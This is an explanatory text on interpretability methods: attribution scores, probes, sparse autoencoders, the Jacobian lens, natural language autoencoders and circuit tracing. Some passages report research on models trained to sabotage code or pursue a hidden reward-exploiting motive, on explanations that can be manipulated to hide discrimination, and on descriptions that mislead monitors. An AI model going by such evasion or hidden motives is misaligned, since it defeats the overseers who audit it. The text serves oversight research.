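In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys the network's learning, so a heatmap that reflects it should change. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

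Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation sends only positive signals backward through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed when the higher layers became random. They still traced the object's outline, much as an edge detector would without any training. Integrated gradients also kept some of the picture's structure, probably because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

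People would probably have preferred the methods that failed, because a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird". These heatmaps were plausible but not faithful to the model. Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, which can also be true of a misleading heatmap.

### Methods that disagree

If the smooth loan score becomes income × history², Ana's Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) are still 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features change from the baseline to her values. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to income and 2/3 to history, while the plain gradient at Ana's position is 1 for income and 2 for history. All three calculations are correct, and their results differ because the methods measure different things.

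Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues showed in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that this happens with real models. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. Many settled them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method, which makes it easy to pick the explanation they hoped for.

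Even a single method can give conflicting rankings when features are correlated. If income and savings rise and fall together, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, so a stable ranking, which stays the same for both, must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in four lines, checked in Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. This matters most to a bank that retrains its model every month, because applicants could get different reasons even though nothing about them or the model's accuracy had changed.

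### What complete and linear scores can't show

A more serious limit applies even to one fixed model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that researchers usually consider strengths:

- **Complete** means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear** means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

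SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Two hypothetical models use only income. The baseline income is $0 and the applicant earns $50,000. The first model's output rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at $50,000, and goes on rising. The second model's output rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at $40,000, then falls to 0.6 at $50,000 and keeps falling. Any complete method gives income a score of 0.4 in both models, so the score doesn't show that a slightly higher income would help the applicant in the first model and hurt them in the second.

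The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range being asked about. A baseline of 0 meets the second requirement if the question is about incomes between $45,000 and $55,000. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that show either of the two behaviors within that range and have simple bends outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

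Now take any procedure that turns the scores into a yes-or-no answer, such as "a positive score means that more income helps". Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting a behavior in the hardest model that has it, and its specificity is its chance of ruling the behavior out in the hardest model that lacks it. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, so no such procedure is guaranteed to beat guessing.

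The theorem compares worst cases, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple one-input models, the sign of the score was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people look at whole regions of a heatmap.

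People do use the scores to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the scores, as Ben's two zeros show.

Some methods still work despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behavior. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable. For larger changes, a developer can alter the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the developer wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect this with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels of a watermark changing together, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000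 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Running that many trials takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model.

### Whether people decide better

An imperfect explanation could still help its reader. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. These people were looking for a fault, though, and snow is easy to see. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were ineffective for detecting shortcuts that users didn't already suspect, especially invisible ones such as a blurred background.

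The most encouraging result for practical work comes from *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Adding heatmaps to the AI's predictions improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7 points. In both tasks, the heatmap directed people to a spot they could inspect themselves.

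Results are worse when the model is systematically wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| AI shown to the clinicians | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

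The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, which should have warned the clinicians. The improvement of about two points was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a 2025 study by Angus Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations that compared the scan with similar examples cut it to 14.3 days, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant. The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians, and some did worse with them than without them.

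So heatmaps can help people find things in an image, but there is little evidence that they protect people from a bad model. When a judge or a doctor has the final say, that protection matters more than help with finding things.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*). An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. One that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. A readable model avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation.

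Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least on tables with meaningful columns. Her example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial system that can draw on more than 130 factors. A readable list can still be unfair, but a defendant can see exactly which rule to object to. Researchers also found the asthma rule in the pneumonia records because they had trained readable models on those records.

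The usual reply is that this doesn't work for images and language. A pixel means nothing by itself, and no model a person could read through comes close to a deep network at recognizing a tumor or answering a question. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos and come fairly close to ordinary networks at tasks such as identifying birds. But a deep network still computes the similarity, and two patches it treats as alike may not look alike to a person.

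Both sides are right, but about different problems. A credit decision usually uses a few dozen entries from a table, so a bank that wants to use a black box should first have to show that it is clearly more accurate than a readable model. For X-rays and text, there is mostly no readable model to use instead.

### What the law asks for

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, cited trade secrets and disclosed little, but the information it did disclose suggested that her credit was very good.

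The court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. However complex the system is, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer gets to see.

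That right covers fully automated decisions. *Article 86* of the AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that these uses include credit scoring. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

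Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. It is less clear how much the article covers so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change it, but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the section that defines which systems are high-risk, to December 2, 2027. A bank could therefore argue that its system doesn't count as high-risk until then. The regulation also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly.

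Attribution scores alone are a poor way to meet these demands. The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, but the scores depend on a baseline and a method that the company chooses. A company could also manipulate the scores. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations didn't show race as the main reason.

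The scores also don't answer the court's question about different data. Ben couldn't tell from his two zeros that he was refused the loan because of his credit history. Using approved applicants as the baseline would fix that by giving his history a score of −1. But an applicant with a bad income and a bad history would then get −0.5 for each, which wrongly suggests that improving just one would help under the bank's rule.

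The bank can answer the question directly by running its model again with different entries and reporting which changes would have led to approval. For Ben, one rerun is enough. Each result is a fact about the model that a regulator can check, though the reruns don't reveal the whole rule. With dozens of entries, the bank has to choose which changes to try, and scores are still useful for deciding which to try first.

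## Finding concepts in a model's activations

Attribution scores link a model's output to its input but skip the layers in between. Researchers can record the activations in those layers, which are lists of numbers, and four tools translate them into concepts people have names for. A probe gets its concepts from a researcher's labels, a sparse autoencoder from a learned dictionary, the Jacobian lens from the model's own vocabulary, and a natural language autoencoder from another language model.

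### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of the input from a model's activations. To build one for French, a researcher runs the model on texts labeled "French" or "not French", records the activations and trains the probe on them. The model's own weights don't change. The usual probe is linear:

probability of French = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and w·h + b is their weighted sum plus a bias, as in a neuron. The function σ turns this total into a number between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 when the total is positive.

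In the earlier French-and-legal example, French text adds 1.4 to the sum of the two neurons' activations, and legal text adds nothing. With both weights set to 1 and a bias of −0.7, the probe's total is therefore 0.7 for any French text and −0.7 for any other text.

The basic check on a probe is its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy shows that the information is in the activations, but a powerful probe may have learned much of the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to find parts of speech in the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing. A linear probe and a small neural network both found parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the random labels, the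 linear probe got about 71% and the neural network about 93%. The neural network's 97% is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could also memorize most of the random labels.

A control task doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Suppose the counting network for exclusive-or had a third hidden neuron that copied x1, with an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could recover x1 perfectly from that neuron, although changing the neuron would never change the output. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

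Probes can also fail on new combinations of concepts if the model stores those concepts in superposition. In the toy model with three features 120° apart, a probe along feature 1's direction reads 1 when only that feature is active. If feature 2 is also active with a strength of 3, the reading drops to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a probe trained on one feature at a time would miss feature 1. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, more generally, compressing many concepts into fewer dimensions can bend a straight boundary so that a linear probe no longer fits it.

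### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation list h as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

- f = ReLU(W·h + c)
- ĥ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …
- loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each fᵢ is the strength of one dictionary entry, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, weighted by λ. Training adjusts W, c and the dictionary.

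Take an activation of (2, 1) and a dictionary with three directions: French (0.6, 0.8), legal (0.8, −0.6) and recipe (−1, 0). With λ at 0.1, three possible decompositions compare as follows:

| French | Legal | Recipe | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

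Two of these rebuild the activation exactly, and the penalty is smaller for the one that leaves out "recipe". The penalty also distorts the result slightly, because strengths of 1.95 and 0.95 give a loss of 0.295, which is a little lower than the exact solution's. This kind of autoencoder therefore tends to underestimate how strong a concept is. Many later designs instead limit the number of active entries directly.

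As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, nothing in this loss requires the entries to make sense to people. A person or a model names each entry after training by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then test whether the name predicts the entry's activity on other text. A name that describes only a correlate of what the entry responds to can pass this test and then fail when the data change.

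The best-known success is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photos. When the team fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge. This showed that the method could find meaningful directions in a commercial model and that at least some of them affected its output. The dictionary still had gaps. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them.

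In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few autoencoder entries could fit the training data but did clearly worse than the ordinary ones on unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

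The DeepMind team then gave this research a lower priority. It thought a tool that had really found a model's concepts should have beaten simple baselines more often by then, though it didn't consider the method useless. It also listed faults such as missing concepts and absorption. In absorption, an entry for "starts with E" might stay inactive on "elephant" because the elephant entry already includes that fact. Training encourages this because the loss is lower with one active entry than with two. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier after comparing probes on more than a hundred datasets.

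Probes are best suited to detecting a known kind of harm, because labeled examples exist. DeepMind's result is therefore stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors than against using them to explore a model. Better dictionaries might also help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also fail on new combinations of concepts, and attribute this more to the directions the autoencoders learn than to how they compute the strength of each direction.

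### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to a middle layer's vector. Normally, this step scores tokens using the last layer's vector. The logit lens works less well in early layers, which represent things in a different format. The J-lens converts the vector to the last layer's format before applying the same step.

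The translation comes from slopes. For each entry of a middle layer's vector, the researchers compute how much a tiny change would alter each entry of the last layer's vector, at the same position and at later ones. The table of these slopes is a Jacobian. Gurnee's team averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_middle

For a new activation h, the lens computes

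token scores = softmax(U · norm(J·h))

where U is the model's own output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The averaging keeps the lens from just returning the answer. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The invented numbers below show how much a small push along a "spider" direction could raise the scores of two tokens in different texts.

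| Text | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| The legs question | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| An article about garden animals | 0.8 | 0 |
| A story set in an attic | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

On the legs question alone, the direction looks like a representation of "8", because the model uses it there to produce that answer. Across many texts, its most consistent effect is to make the word "spider" more likely. On the real prompt, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers before the model answered "8".

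### Swapping and removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the spider and ant components of the activations and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle step (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer (the number of legs), which suggests that the model represents the animal first and looks up its legs later. If the spider vector simply had some "8" mixed into it, both swaps should work at the same depth.

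The same swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. After the team replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 such question types, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling their strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

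These word-related components make up a small part of the activations. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the team built representations of middle steps such as "China" without using the lens, then split each into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which had most of the variance, changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team also held the J-lens part fixed.

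In the removal experiment, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero and made the model's translations, summaries and poems worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly dropped, so the deletion didn't simply break the model.

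A concept can appear in the lens without affecting a particular task, just as a probe can find information the model doesn't use. "Spanish" appeared in the lens both when the model answered questions about a Spanish passage and when it continued the passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" during these tasks, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

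Conversely, a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information or isn't using it. When given text with lines of a fixed width, the model continued it with line breaks in about the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long the lines were.

### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which specialized processes share a few pieces of information at a time through a common channel, making that information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They argue that the J-lens components play a similar role in a language model. They don't claim that a model has the brain's whole architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

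Part of the match follows from the method. The lens selects directions that make the model more likely to output certain words, so these directions should affect its descriptions of its own processing. The results on two-step questions are better evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee that unstated intermediate steps will appear or that swapping them will change the answer.

Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Nanda accepted that models have a working memory for intermediate results and reported repeating the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He was less sure of the finer details and gave no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer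 worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so those prompts give weaker evidence about the order of the two.

Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of ordinary coding answers. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

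An attempt to replicate the method on two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, failed. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. The main test was how well each lens recovered the model's next token, which is a poor test of a tool meant to reveal intermediate steps that the model doesn't state. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, a task it is designed for. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and suits the logit lens unusually well, so the failure is weak evidence about large models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, reproduced the spider example on a Qwen model and offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. It warns that swaps are easy to overdo on small models.

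Two later versions improved on the J-lens. The R-lens changes how the slopes pass backward through the layers, so that fewer errors build up. In one test, on a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is a preliminary remedy for noisy positions. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the groups with learned weights that mostly remove the unhelpful groups.

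These versions also affect the workspace claim. Gurnee's team found little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers and placed the start of the workspace after them, but acknowledged that the lens might fail at that depth. The R-lens results suggest that the original lens did miss some content there. A separate experiment without the lens still supports a change at about that point. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, early layers also held a blend, but later ones settled on one country or the other.

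### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens returns a list of single tokens, which is a clumsy way to express a thought such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that produces sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.

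Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After that, the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team reports the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. For example, if the NLA's loss were 0.15 and the loss from guessing the average were 0.50, the share would be 0.7. The measured share was 0.3–0.4 after the initial summaries and 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

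Rewording a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the score depends mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

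Reading an NLA's descriptions has helped researchers find faulty training examples. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The foreign language appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

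A more systematic test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behavior. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, which weakens the case that they are good at finding what nobody has labeled. They had helped in earlier work, but only after being trained on the data that gave the model its motive.

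The NLA's advantage is large, though it still failed in most attempts. We also can't easily be sure that its descriptions came from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, and its own weights already contained the relevant facts. This matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, unless they treat the description as a reading of one activation.

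### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

An NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions mislead human readers. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "French" for Spanish and "Spanish" for French, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstructed activations would be the same, but anyone reading the descriptions would get the language wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth, because any such relabeling leaves the score unchanged.

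Fraser-Taliente's team uses the initial summaries to guard against private codes and penalizes descriptions that drift from their style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Descriptions in ordinary English can also be false, as when one description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Descriptions were more reliable about themes than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true.

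Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. An AI judge read a description and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92–100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

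This pattern fits the training, because a description of the right topic already brings the rebuilt activation close to the original, and the loss doesn't compare that description with a similar but false one. Private codes don't explain the result for Qwen, since a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse with Qwen's descriptions. The models tested are much smaller than Claude, so the figures may be better for Anthropic's own NLAs.

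Deleting claims to see which ones matter doesn't solve the problem either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but only on average. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

Even a successful edit can be interpreted in more than one way. In one experiment, a prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made the model give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente's team takes this as evidence of the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that editing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, could have the same effect. The experiment shows that the activation affects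 the model's choice, but not that it represents a belief.

### What each tool can miss or invent

| Tool | Output | What it can miss | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A probability for one concept | Anything nobody labeled | A role for information the model doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active dictionary entries | Concepts missing from the dictionary, or absorbed by another entry | A neat label for an entry that responds to something else |
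| J-lens | A ranked list of tokens | Concepts without a single token, and much automatic processing | Stray tokens, especially in early layers |
| NLA | A short description | Information that barely affects reconstruction, or that is in another layer | Specific, fluent and false claims |

Different tools can give different results for the same activation. Denamganaï gave both models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to establish whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe had the advantage of being trained specifically to detect the hint's effect, and someone who didn't already suspect the hint wouldn't have built it.

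Errors are also easier to notice in the J-lens's output than in an NLA's. A stray token in the J-lens usually looks like noise, while an invented sentence from an NLA looks just like a true one. The reader can check an NLA's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but has no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

The choice of method also depends on how much computation is available. A linear probe adds almost no computation to running a model, so a company can use it on all its traffic. Nanda found that about ten short texts were enough to build a useful J-lens. Training an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so researchers have to choose which parts of a long conversation to read.

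The more expressive tools are best used to propose explanations, which should then be tested with another method. Fraser-Taliente's team did this when Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The team then traced which internal features had influenced the answer, and found that the model's earlier result had influenced it more than the calculator's.

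## Tracing how a model computes an answer

A probe or a lens shows what a model represents at one point. To explain how the model gets from a question to an answer, researchers also need to know which parts pass information to which others. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers find circuits mainly by altering a model's activations and measuring how the answer changes.

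### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. The change in the output is the effect of that value.

The counting network for exclusive-or, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, is small enough to patch by hand. It outputs 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1). The table shows the effect of replacing values in the second run with those from the first.

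| Copied from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Copying h1 raises the output, so the fall from 1 to 0 must come from h2. A weakness of patching is that it can put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, as in the third row, where h1 and h2 both equal 1. A large model may behave oddly in such a state.

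For a language model, the two inputs can be prompts that differ in one word. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer should be "John". Suppose the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If copying one part's output from the first run into the second raises this difference from −3 to 1.5, that part has restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%. A part that only raises it to −2.9 has restored about 2% and probably matters little for this choice.

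Unlike a probe, patching tests whether the model uses the information, but it can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here mention a store, so comparing them can't show what the store contributes.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name.

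Each attention block in a transformer contains several heads, each with its own attention weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the circuit uses 26 of them. On the sentence about Mary and John, it works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
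2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this information from the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from John.
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary", the remaining name, and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backward from the output. They used path patching, a narrower form of patching that changes a head's effect only along a chosen route, such as directly to the output or to one other head. To test what the early heads pass on, they altered the position information from step 1, which had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect. So the early heads mainly pass on where the name was, like a pointer in a computer program.

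Two more types of head were harder to explain. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When the team disabled all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup name movers, took over. This self-repair makes patching less reliable, since disabling an important part may have almost no effect.

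### Testing whether the circuit is complete

To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original score difference.

A circuit that reproduces the model's answers may still leave out parts the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A researcher who found one might stop looking, because it would reproduce the model's answers perfectly. Wang's team therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, the two should get worse by similar amounts whichever heads are removed.

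The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The circuit did well when the team removed random subsets or whole types of head. But a search for the worst subsets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original score difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, or at least failed its hardest test. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the original score difference more closely than the full circuit did, but it also failed the easier completeness tests.

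The explanation did predict a new error. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" repeated the correct name, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

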